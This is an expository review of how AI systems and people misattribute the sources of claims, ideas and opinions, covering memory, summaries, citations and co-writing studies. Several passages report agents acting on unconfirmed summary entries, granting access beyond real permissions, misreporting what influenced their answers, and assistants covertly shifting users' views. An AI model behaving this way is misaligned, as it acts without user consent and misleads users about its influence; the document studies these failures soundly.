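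Cursor can prevent the damage before anyone knows whether the software or the model mixed up the speakers. Its software handles everything the user types, so it can refuse to treat any choice or approval as the user's unless it matches something entered in the input box.

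## Claims from documents, summaries and stored memories

A model that works with documents can credit a document's claim to the user, credit its own background knowledge to a document, or cite the wrong document. These errors need separate tests, because a model that avoids one may still make the others. Summaries and stored memories add to the problem by deleting the text that would show where a claim came from.

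### Search results credited to the user

In 2025, users of the assistant made by the search company Kagi reported that Claude treated its own search results as material they had supplied. In one long exchange, the assistant searched for why wolves howl at the moon, then told the user "you just shared XML data" (a format for structured data). It apologised when the user objected, but soon made the same claim again. When the user wrote "Just hopeless.", it replied that the message contained a block of XML and those two words. Another report, about Claude 3.7, described the same problem coming back after an earlier fix.

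These reports are anecdotes, and nobody outside the company can confirm the cause without the raw requests. But Claude's replies repeatedly asserted that old search results had arrived with the newest message. If the harness attached the stored results to every new user message, that assertion would be accurate and the apologies would be the mistake. A tool result that appeared once in the user role could also lead a model to attribute it to the user, but that would not explain why the data seemed to keep arriving.

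No published study appears to measure how often models attribute a document's claims to the user. To test this, a user could paste in an article, ask the model to criticize it, and then discuss something else for a while. The tester would then ask the model what the user thinks of the article's thesis. Repeating the conversation with the article in a tool result instead of the user's message would show how much the format matters.

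### Whether an answer came from the context or from training

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on whether models can correctly report when supplied information has changed their answer. The researchers asked models questions together with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, then asked each question four more times without it. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of those four runs, or didn't give it when the information was present. The model also had to state what its answer had relied on.

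Eleven frontier models were tested on whether they credited a user's suggestions that had influenced them and not those that hadn't. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of suggestion, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Nine acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also credited the user in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

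For documents, the evidence comes from small open models. Qwen3-8B scored 0.66 on passages that argued for a wrong answer, and it tended to credit the passage even when the passage had not affected its answer. With user suggestions, it made the opposite error and almost never credited the user. Zhou and colleagues then trained the model on statements corrected using their removal test, which raised its score on the passages to between 0.77 and 0.84. The training had to cover several kinds of source, because training on user suggestions alone lowered the model's score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53.

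Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested what such a statement depends on. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the "context" or from the model's "knowledge". When they removed or replaced the document after the model had answered, the reported source never changed. In other runs they left the document alone but copied in the internal states for the question and answer from a run where these were worded identically but the document was different. The reported source then always matched the copied states. The models were therefore relying on something left over from producing the answer, rather than simply rereading the document.

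The models' statements can still be inaccurate. The experiment used only runs in which the original statement matched what the researchers expected, and the expected statement could be misleading. When a document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported "context" as their source, even though they answered "Paris" from memory when the document was irrelevant. This is a false attribution by Zhou and colleagues' definition.

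A model's reasoning is also not a reliable guide to whether it accepted a document's claim. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave eight model versions documents containing wrong answers and found 71 pairs of responses in which a model accepted the document under one instruction and rejected it under another. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784) as in pairs where the model gave the same answer twice (0.817). In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer in both responses, then partly accepted the claim that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the other.

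*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that automatic attribution methods also performed near chance at separating what came from the document from what the model already knew. A user can run a simple removal test by asking the same question several times in new chats without the document. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the document to reach it.

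### Citing the wrong document

A citation can support a claim and still name the wrong source. Suppose a search returns a signed contract and an old draft, both with a notice period of 60 days. If the model took the figure from the contract but cites the draft, a check that the cited document supports the claim will pass. The model might also have used neither document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from its training and then attach a citation that happens to look right.

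*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) separates some of these cases by scoring whether the model cited the right document, whether it cited the right passage, and whether that passage supports the claim. Most available figures measure only the last of these. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which only 51.5% of cited statements were fully supported, and another in which up to 90% of medical responses were not fully supported. These figures are not comparable because the second counts whole responses, and a single unsupported statement can make a response fail. Neither measures how often a current model cites the wrong document.

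Even a correct citation can leave unclear who made a claim. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested AI tools on documents for journalists, found that a model stated concerns from someone quoted in a news article as its own assertions. A link to the article would be correct, but readers would not know whose concerns they were.

### How "maybe" becomes a preference

Compaction and long-term memory can change a claim's source in several small steps. In this invented example, a model suggests a database and the user does not commit to it:

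| Stage | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The model suggests PostgreSQL, and the user answers "maybe" | |
| Summary | "User chose PostgreSQL" | A suggestion became a decision, and the model's part in it disappeared |
| Stored memory | "User prefers PostgreSQL" | A decision about one project became a general preference |
| Later session | The model sets up PostgreSQL "as you prefer" | The preference became permission to act |

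A summary that says the user chose PostgreSQL reads the same whether or not the user did. *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (2026) studied a version of this problem in translation. Some languages have no neutral everyday word for "brother", so a summary in one of them may have to say "younger brother" even if nobody mentioned his age. Someone who has only the summary can't tell whether the user stated that detail, so either trusting or doubting it could be a mistake.

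Many compaction prompts call for the kind of entry that goes wrong in the example. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 18 call for the decisions made so far. In summaries written with the prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent, they found that 21% of the entries listed as decisions had no support in a tool result or an earlier summary. The 21% figure is not a misattribution rate, because the user's original request did not count as support and the automatic judge tended to overcount unsupported entries.

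In their analysis of failures, the agent caused 29 of 35 failed runs by acting on a specific entry in the summary, and 22 of those entries had no support. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for.

Summaries of ordinary chats also contain attribution errors. Ramnath and colleagues had annotators check summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of 192 conversations between people and an AI. They found that 24% of the summaries either mixed up the speakers or put turns in the wrong order, and 20.8% presented something a speaker had said as a fact. The conversations had only 4 to 20 turns, and newer models may summarise them better.

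### What memory systems store

Systems differ in what they allow into a user's record and whether they keep the sources. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), GAIA accepts the user's own statements as evidence but excludes the assistant's claims. Another system, Miru, stores impressions that the model forms during the conversation. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing product, lists Mem0 as losing a fact's source when it updates the fact and Memobase as deleting sources altogether.

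*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, handle a remark that later goes out of date. Early in each session, someone mentioned that Alice had become an administrator. Alice then lost the role, but no one mentioned this in the session. In all four sessions, both products stored the promotion as a plain fact. An agent using these memories granted 69% of access requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem, including every one that exceeded Alice's real permissions. When the session included the correction, both products updated the record and the agent granted none. The test was small and artificial, but the failure occurred without an attacker or an obvious malfunction.

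Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the database example in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. They wrote pairs of conversation histories, each 18 sessions long, in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches. The user accepted the proposal in one history and moved on without responding in the other. When the situation came up later, the agent was supposed to act in the first case and ask in the second.

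Across four models and several memory systems, agents got both halves right in at most 23% of pairs, while flipping a coin between acting and asking would average 25%. With the full conversation history, the four models got only 3% to 14% of pairs right. With that history, they were also 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out an action that the assistant had proposed and the user had ignored than one the assistant had never proposed.

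Chen and colleagues then looked at the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. The histories were synthetic and the models were mostly smaller, cheaper ones, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents. Real users do often ignore proposals, though. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals.

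### Keep the source and the user's words

A memory entry should record who proposed something, how the other party responded, and where in the conversation this happened. The memory format in *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) has fields for the speaker, the certainty of the claim and the source messages. *DyadMem* (2026) gives an example entry that begins "the user accepted the assistant's dinner plan", which preserves both parties' roles. For the database, the entry might read: "The assistant suggested PostgreSQL (message 14). The user answered 'maybe' (message 15). Undecided."

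Recording whether the user accepted each proposal helps some models a great deal. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-Flash got 7% of pairs right when Chen and colleagues gave it only the content of the proposals, and 73% when they added whether the user had accepted each one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed near zero even with that information.

Recording who made a claim does not reliably keep a model from acting on it. Kwon gave five models the false claim that Alice was an administrator, in different wordings. When the claim had no attribution, each model granted 81% of requests. When it began with "a user states", four models still granted 79% to 81%, and the fifth granted 47%. When it began with "a user thinks", none granted any. Keeping a hedge such as "maybe" may therefore matter more than recording that the user said it. A correctly attributed claim can also be untrue, since, as *Eywa*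 notes, a memory system can faithfully preserve a false or sarcastic remark.

### Quote the original message before acting

A model should find and quote the message in which the user made a choice before acting on that choice. If it can quote only its own suggestion and a "maybe" from the user, it should ask. This requires the harness to keep the original messages where the model can search them, and to tell the model that they exist. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) observes that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it.

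Chen and colleagues tested a stricter version of this check. Their software kept a ledger of who had proposed and accepted what. Before any consequential action, it applied fixed rules and checked the original dialogue for anything the ledger might have missed. With LangMem as the memory system, unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. These drops reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much checking the original dialogue helped, although performance got worse without that step. Even with the full system, DeepSeek got only 36% of pairs right and Qwen 51%, so a person should still confirm actions that would be hard to undo.

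### Compare the summary with the original

The comparison has to happen before the harness discards the messages. Min and Chen automated part of it by deleting every summary entry that had no support in a tool result or the previous summary. Across two benchmarks and two models, this raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Their method does not suit the database example well, because it does not check whether the user agreed to something.

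There is also little evidence so far that another model can do that check reliably. When Ramnath and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find speaker mix-ups in summaries, their balanced accuracy was 59% to 73%. For changes of meaning, such as turning a question into a statement, it was 48% to 55%, which is close to chance. Replacing "maybe" with "chose" is a change of this kind. A person should therefore check entries against the user's own words, at least those that record a choice, a permission or a prohibition.

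A single check early in a long session will miss later errors. Min and Chen found that only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and tasks in one summary reappeared in the next, but the model kept adding new ones, so each summary still contained about four.

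## Testing whether people take the AI's ideas for their own

A faulty summary can record a model's suggestion as the user's decision. People can also misremember someone else's idea as their own, and psychologists have been measuring how often this happens since 1989. Most of their experiments involved two to four people in a room together, but a recent study of people working with a chatbot makes it possible to check how far the results apply to conversations with AI.

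### The three-stage test

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the standard test for cryptomnesia. It has three stages:

1. Generate. The members of a group take turns giving answers aloud, such as kinds of fruit, and the experimenter records who gave each one.
2. Recall own. Later, each person lists the answers they gave themselves and leaves out everyone else's.
3. Generate new. Each person then gives further answers that nobody has given yet.

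In the second stage, when participants recall their own answers, the experimenter counts an answer as borrowed if another member gave it. In the third, when they produce new answers, an answer counts as borrowed if it came up in the first stage. In Brown and Murphy's groups of four, 75% of participants borrowed at least once when recalling their answers and 70% when producing new ones, according to the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted on the website The Marginalian (2014).

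Those figures are the percentage of people who borrowed at least one answer. The percentage of answers that were borrowed was much lower, about 9% in the third stage, according to *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009), a student paper that reviews this research. The two kinds of figure are compatible because someone who gives 16 answers, with a 9% chance of borrowing each time, has a 78% chance of borrowing at least once.

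The second stage tests source memory, which is memory for who said what. A user who tells a colleague "the discount was my idea, the AI only worked out the figures" may be making an error of this kind. People who make errors in the third stage don't realise that they have met the answer before, like a manager who proposes a chatbot's product name as a new idea.

A computer can take the place of the other people in these experiments. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they borrowed substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The experiment shows that people borrow from machines, but not that they borrow more readily from machines than from people, because the puzzles differed from Brown and Murphy's task.

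### Improving an idea makes it feel like one's own

People usually work on an idea between hearing it and claiming it as their own. To imitate this in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) added a step after the first stage. Participants imagined and rated a quarter of the group's ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, and heard another quarter again. The remaining ideas did not come up again. A week later, participants tried to recall their own ideas and produce new ones.

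Imagining ideas and improving them helped people equally to remember the ideas they had come up with, but only improving them made people claim more of other people's ideas as their own. Perfect and Stark (2012) report in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* that improving ideas roughly tripled the rate, and that doing so on two occasions could raise the number of claimed ideas to 13 times the usual level.

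Perfect and Stark's own two experiments had 27 and 29 students, in groups of four. One asked for unusual uses for objects such as a brick, and the other for ways to improve the university, the city centre and student life. Each student met 12 ideas from other people under each basic treatment, so the averages convert into percentages:

| What the student did with other people's ideas | Claimed a week later: uses for objects | Claimed a week later: student life |
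|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| Imagined and rated them | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Thought of three improvements to each | 11.3% | 13.3% |

These percentages look small because people recalled few ideas of any kind. Of the improved ideas that students listed as their own, 36% in the first experiment and 41% in the second came from someone else. The students could leave blanks and were told not to guess, so pressure to fill the page is unlikely to explain this. Brown and Murphy had required a fixed number of answers, which makes some of the borrowing in their study harder to interpret.

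An improved idea contains more detail than one that is only imagined, which may be why improving has this effect and imagining doesn't. Stark and Perfect (2006), in *Elaboration inflation*, tested this by having one participant improve an idea and another imagine the improved version. The second participant did not claim the idea more often, even though it was just as detailed. In later work, they told people that judges had rated some ideas more highly than others. The number of improvements a person had made predicted how often they recalled an idea as their own, but the idea's supposed quality did not.

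The 2012 experiments ruled out a third explanation, that people improve ideas to suit their own lives and then recognise themselves in the result. Students made half of the improvements for their own use and half for somebody over 65. They later claimed both kinds of idea as their own at nearly the same rate.

The most likely remaining cause is the effort of thinking up the improvement. Improving an idea feels much like coming up with it, and leaves similar traces in memory. If so, chatbot users should run little risk of mistaking a suggestion for their own when they only read it or ask the model to improve it. The risk should be highest when they develop the suggestion themselves, which careful users are often told to do.

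### People also give their own ideas away

In the second stage of Brown and Murphy's test, people try to list only their own ideas. This can reveal when they claim someone else's ideas, but not how many of their own they would have credited to someone else. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, therefore had pairs of people take turns giving answers, and later asked each person to recall their partner's answers as well as their own.

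People made both mistakes. Lists of the partner's answers contained about twice the proportion of wrong-source answers that lists of people's own answers did, after a day and after a week. This is partly because people remember their own answers better, so more of them are available to end up on the wrong list. In a follow-up, participants sorted everything they recalled into two columns:

| Time since the session | Own answers credited to the partner | Partner's answers claimed as own |
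|---|---|---|
| One day | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| One week | 17.2% | 22.1% |

The difference between the columns was not statistically significant, so when people do no further work on the ideas, they show no clear tendency to claim others' ideas or give away their own. Improving ideas seems to shift the errors towards claiming. Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, paired participants with an actor who posed as an expert on one of two topics. Participants gave ideas away more often than they claimed them, unless they had improved the ideas, in which case claiming was more frequent.

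The actor's supposed expertise did not affect which ideas people recalled as their own, but when asked for new ideas in the third stage, participants reproduced more of the actor's ideas on the topic of expertise. An earlier experiment that Elliman describes had a similar result with suggestions for reducing traffic accidents. People later offered 13% of the suggestions as their own new ones if they believed town planners had made them, and 8% if they believed students had. A user who thinks of the AI as an expert may be more likely to repeat its suggestions later as new ideas, though neither experiment involved an AI.

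In experiments, people in larger groups more often credited their own ideas to others and less often claimed others' ideas as their own, perhaps because any half-remembered idea had most likely come from someone else. Chatbot users, who usually read far more than they type, might credit the AI with too many of the ideas for the same reason.

### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues ran the closest test with a chatbot. Their 184 participants were adults in the United States and Britain, and three quarters of them used AI tools at least several times a week.

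Each participant received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five short ideas for each. They then wrote one sentence about each of the 40 ideas. A chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini was available for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so participants could use it for both an idea and its sentence, only one of them, or neither. Participants had to copy their answer from the chatbot when it was available, editing only by deleting words, and had to type everything themselves when it wasn't.

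About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they chose "on my own" or "with AI support" for the source of the idea, did the same for the wording, and rated their confidence. The original ideas did not appear on the screen. Fewer than one in ten participants had guessed that the second session would be about memory.

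Zindulka and colleagues reported how often people were right. Because each question had only two answers, the remainder shows which way people were wrong:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Errors about the idea | Errors about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 7.6% credited to the AI | 8.5% credited to the AI |
| AI | Participant | 62.3% claimed as own | 21.0% credited to the AI |
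| Participant | AI | 36.0% credited to the AI | 20.0% claimed as own |
| AI | AI | 20.7% claimed as own | 10.8% claimed as own |

The figures, which are estimates from a statistical model for solutions that people recognised, show that people do take the AI's ideas for their own. When participants had written a sentence about an idea from the AI, they claimed the idea as their own more often than not.

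Averaged over both kinds of sentence, people claimed about 42% of the AI's ideas as their own and credited the AI with about 22% of theirs. When they judged who had written a sentence, the two error rates were almost equal, at about 15% each, so people favoured themselves only when judging whose idea it was.

### What a 65% drop in the odds means

Zindulka and colleagues found that, compared with doing everything alone, using AI for just the idea cut the odds of correctly attributing the sentence by 65%, and using it for just the sentence cut them by 63%. These are changes in odds, so accuracy itself fell by much less than 65 percentage points.

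Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For people who did everything alone, accuracy was 91.5%:

odds = 0.915 ÷ 0.085 ≈ 10.8

A 65% cut leaves 35% of that:

10.8 × 0.35 ≈ 3.8

accuracy = 3.8 ÷ (1 + 3.8) ≈ 79%

Accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points. The effect on accuracy for ideas was much larger. When the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, the odds of a correct answer fell by 95%. This took accuracy from 92.4% to 37.7%, a drop of nearly 55 points that left it below the 50% expected from random answers.

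### Why mixed work was the hardest to remember

Participants saw the sentence again but not the idea, so they had more to go on when judging where the wording came from. The researchers' multinomial analysis suggests that people truly remembered the source of 62% of the sentences they recognised and 39% of the ideas. They had to guess or infer the source of the other ideas.

Participants may have inferred that whoever wrote a sentence also had the idea. That inference is correct only when the idea and the wording came from the same source, which fits the pattern in the table. Participants' own accounts are also consistent with this explanation. When asked how they had decided, 58% mentioned features of the writing, such as tone, grammar or British versus American spelling.

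The experiments on improvement suggest a second cause. Someone who turns the AI's keywords into a sentence has to work out what the idea involves, and may later mistake the memory of that work for a memory of having the idea. This would explain why people claimed the AI's idea as their own after writing the sentence (62%) more often than they credited the AI with their own idea after it had written the sentence (36%). But the guessing habit described earlier would produce some of the same difference, because people who are guessing lean slightly towards "on my own" for ideas. Showing participants only the idea instead of the sentence would help separate these explanations.

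The 62% is not comparable with the 11% to 13% in Perfect and Stark's experiments. Their students had to retrieve ideas from memory and could leave blanks, whereas here the solution was on the screen and people had to choose one of two answers.

Some participants may also have had good reason to say "on my own". A person could have typed their own idea into the chatbot and copied back its version, and the researchers would still have counted the idea as made with AI. But this can't explain the main contrast, because the same thing could have happened when the AI also wrote the sentence, and in that case people claimed only 21% of the ideas.

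### Confidence was misleading where errors were most common

Participants' confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for AI ideas they had written up themselves, though fewer than four in ten of their answers were right. Their confidence was only five points higher for work they had done entirely alone, where more than nine in ten answers were right. For the AI ideas they had written up, participants were even slightly more confident when wrong (the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.09). When an employee has written up an AI's suggestion, their certainty that the idea was their own is therefore not useful evidence that it was.

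At the end, participants also estimated their overall accuracy. They overrated it by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These are ratios, so someone who got 60% right would on average have estimated about 67% for ideas and 64% for sentences. Part of the excess may come from the scoring. The researchers counted it as an error when a participant didn't recognise a solution. But participants never assigned a source to those solutions, so they may have left them out when asked what share of ideas or texts they had assigned correctly.

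### Longer delays and real chats

The study, which appeared at a conference in April 2026, used one delay of about a week, and participants created everything in a single session that lasted 75 minutes on average. Hollins and colleagues found that both kinds of error more than doubled between the first day and the seventh, which suggests that the delay matters a great deal. Perfect and Stark also report that a longer delay magnifies the effect of improving an idea. Someone filling in a form about AI use months after writing a report may therefore do worse than these participants, though we can only guess how much worse.

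Real chats differ from the study in ways that could strengthen or weaken the result. A user may return to one idea dozens of times, and repeatedly improving an idea had the largest effects in the earlier experiments. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study could only delete words from the AI's text, so the study didn't test memory for sentences that both parties rewrote. But a user can normally check the chat history, which the participants didn't have because the purpose was to measure memory alone.

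If people recognise AI-written sentences partly by their style, they should be worse at recognising them when the model imitates their own writing. Zindulka and colleagues did not test this.

### Not noticing, forgetting and keeping quiet

People can also fail to credit an AI because they never noticed that it was the source. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 adults in Germany a short text about nutrition that ChatGPT had written. About half of them were also shown a note directly below the text saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. When later asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it, 58.5% of the people shown the note answered no. Those who identified the AI tended to have more education and to know more about nutrition.

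Participants were asked the question after they had rated the text and drafted a message to a friend about it. Some of the 58.5% may never have read the note, and others may have read it and forgotten it within minutes. Asking half of the readers straight after the text would show which happened more often. If those readers did just as badly, most of them had never noticed the note. This matters because a more prominent label might help people who overlook the note but would do less for people who forget it.

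A person can also know perfectly well that an AI wrote something and still put only their own name on it. In 2024, Draxler and colleagues described this as the AI Ghostwriter Effect: people felt little ownership of text that an AI had generated, but did not publicly declare the AI as its author. Zindulka and colleagues point out that this and honest forgetting can leave the same gap in a byline. Asking the person at different times, and in private as well as in public, can tell the cases apart:

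| What happened | Asked at once, in private | Asked a week later, in private | Public byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed the AI's part | Leaves out the AI | Leaves out the AI | Leaves out the AI |
| Noticed, then forgot | Credits the AI | Leaves out the AI | Leaves out the AI |
| Knows, but claims authorship | Credits the AI | Credits the AI | Leaves out the AI |

This works only if the private answers are honest, so they should carry no penalty. A teacher or employer who sees only the byline can't tell which of the three happened. An accusation of dishonesty needs other evidence, such as a message in which the person discussed the AI's part.

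### Remedies that researchers have tested

Offering people money to be accurate helped very little. In the second experiment by Stark and colleagues, participants could earn money by avoiding other people's ideas. Elliman reports that errors fell slightly, but 75% of participants still claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs and 92% repeated at least one old idea as new. Nobody earned the reward. Trying harder to be honest does not correct these errors if the memory itself is misleading.

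Asking people to consider the source works better, at least for new ideas. Elliman describes experiments from 1997 in which people solving problems borrowed less when told to check carefully where each new idea came from. They also borrowed less when tested alone with the experimenter, and more when rushed. A user about to present a list of "new" ideas could therefore check whether each one came up in a chat.

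*Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* (Lange, Hollins and Bach, 2017) supports the same conclusion, though it concerns body movements. Pairs of people took turns forming body shapes and tried the next day to reproduce either their own or their partner's. Without a distracting task, people recalling their own movements included an average of 2.6 of their partner's in one experiment, and 0.95 in a later one that asked them to monitor their recall carefully. The two experiments used different people, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

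Careful checking did not remove the effect of improving an idea, which matters for work with AI. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* reproduces an abstract about an experiment in which people explicitly judged the source of each idea and still claimed more of the ideas they had improved. According to Elliman, they claimed 8.8% of improved ideas, compared with 3.3% of imagined ones and 3.1% of those they had only heard again.

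How someone asks about the sources may also matter. In *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism*, people confused their ideas with a partner's more often when the partner was of the same sex, but not when they recalled both people's ideas at the same time. So it is probably better to ask "Which of these were yours, and which were the AI's?" than "What were your ideas?" It also seems better to ask this the first time people try to remember. *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* reports that people made more source errors about seen and imagined pictures after recalling them without considering where they came from.

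Zindulka and colleagues suggest that either the person or the AI should handle each piece of work from idea to wording. Their results support this as an aid to memory, since people were right about the idea's source 79% of the time when the AI did both, and 38% or 64% when the work was mixed. But handing both steps to the AI also made people less likely to remember the solution at all, so it is a questionable way to help them remember whom to credit.

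People are often advised to write down their own ideas before opening the chat. The written list helps if they keep it unedited and check it later instead of trying to remember what was on it. Producing ideas first does not protect memory by itself. In the one relevant experiment, a 1995 study that Elliman summarises, half of the participants produced their solutions 20 minutes before the computer produced its own, and the other half 20 minutes after. Those who went first borrowed more from the computer, apparently because their own solutions had faded more by the time of the test.

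## Testing whether people absorb the AI's opinions and its version of events

People who wrote up an AI's idea often remembered it as their own. The researchers could show this because they had recorded where each idea came from, but such a record rarely exists for opinions. If someone starts a chat undecided about standardised tests and ends it in favour of them, the AI may have persuaded them, writing about the subject may have settled their view, or they may have leaned that way all along.

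A study has to meet three conditions before anyone can say that a user took the AI's conclusion for their own:

| Condition | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The view moved | The same person's answers before and after, or a comparison with a randomly assigned control group | The user agrees with the AI afterwards |
| The AI caused the move | Random assignment to different AIs or to no AI, with everything else the same | The view changed during the chat |
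| The user credits the view to themselves or denies the influence | Answers about where the view came from, given by the people whose views moved | The user didn't notice that the AI was biased |

The last cell matters because a person can think an assistant was balanced and still know that it changed their mind, as a good textbook might. For memories of events, the third condition means the person reports having seen something that only the AI mentioned.

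### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that later studies of writing assistants build on. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, and did not tell the participants.

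In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size (d, the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation) was small for both assistants, at 0.22 for the favourable one and 0.19 for the critical one. With a d of 0.22, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 59% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

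Random assignment meets the first two conditions. For the third, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about the assistant, and split the answers by whether it had argued for or against the participant's likely opinion:

| | Assistant agreed with the participant | Assistant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument | 34% | About 20% |

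So most participants did not acknowledge any influence, but the people whose views changed may be among those who did. A rise from 35% to 45% could come from as few as one participant in ten changing their view, and at least two in ten said the assistant had affected them. To meet the third condition, the researchers would need to show that views also changed among those who denied the influence.

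Participants' memories of their earlier opinions may be better evidence of absorption. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the writing task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand. Since participants were assigned to groups at random, the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same, yet the assistant affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants apparently remembered their old opinion as closer to the assistant's than it had been, and people who misremember in this way will not notice that their opinion changed.

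Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those whose AI assistant suggested text in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their views shifted less than those of the assistant users. Even the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested text moved towards the assistant's position.

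The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured everyone's opinion weeks earlier, which avoids the commitment problem and reliance on memory. People who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, and the control group did not. This is the best evidence so far on the first two conditions.

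It is also fairly good evidence on the third. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of participants with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. If everyone who denied the influence had kept their views, the remaining minority would have had to move by about a point each to produce the average shift, which is possible but a large change for one short essay.

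The experiments don't show why writing with the assistant had this effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily. The second would itself be a misattribution, because writers would be treating sentences shaped by the AI as evidence of their own beliefs. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's suggestions, which may be another cause. In the older experiments on cryptomnesia, improving someone else's idea made people claim it as their own.

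### Why warnings helped in some experiments and not in others

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Scientific American).

Warnings have helped elsewhere. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes, and then without it. In one experiment, participants who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions and picked up less of its bias than those who had read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but warned participants who had the AI's help still made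 more errors than people who had worked without it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of notice on 1,500 adults in Britain. Each participant talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after:

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
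| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label added little, because 98% to 99% of each group already knew they had talked to an AI. The longer notice stated the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide its goal. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect in a study of 2,144 Americans, some of whom were warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

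These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but they all fit the explanation that a warning can help only if people can tell what to apply it to. In a debate with a chatbot, its arguments appear under its own name. In the tissue task, participants could check each suggestion by looking at the colour of the cells. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the user's own sentence, so a warned writer may know that the assistant is biased without knowing which of their thoughts came from it. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the same warning but showing each suggestion in a separate box labelled with the assistant's name.

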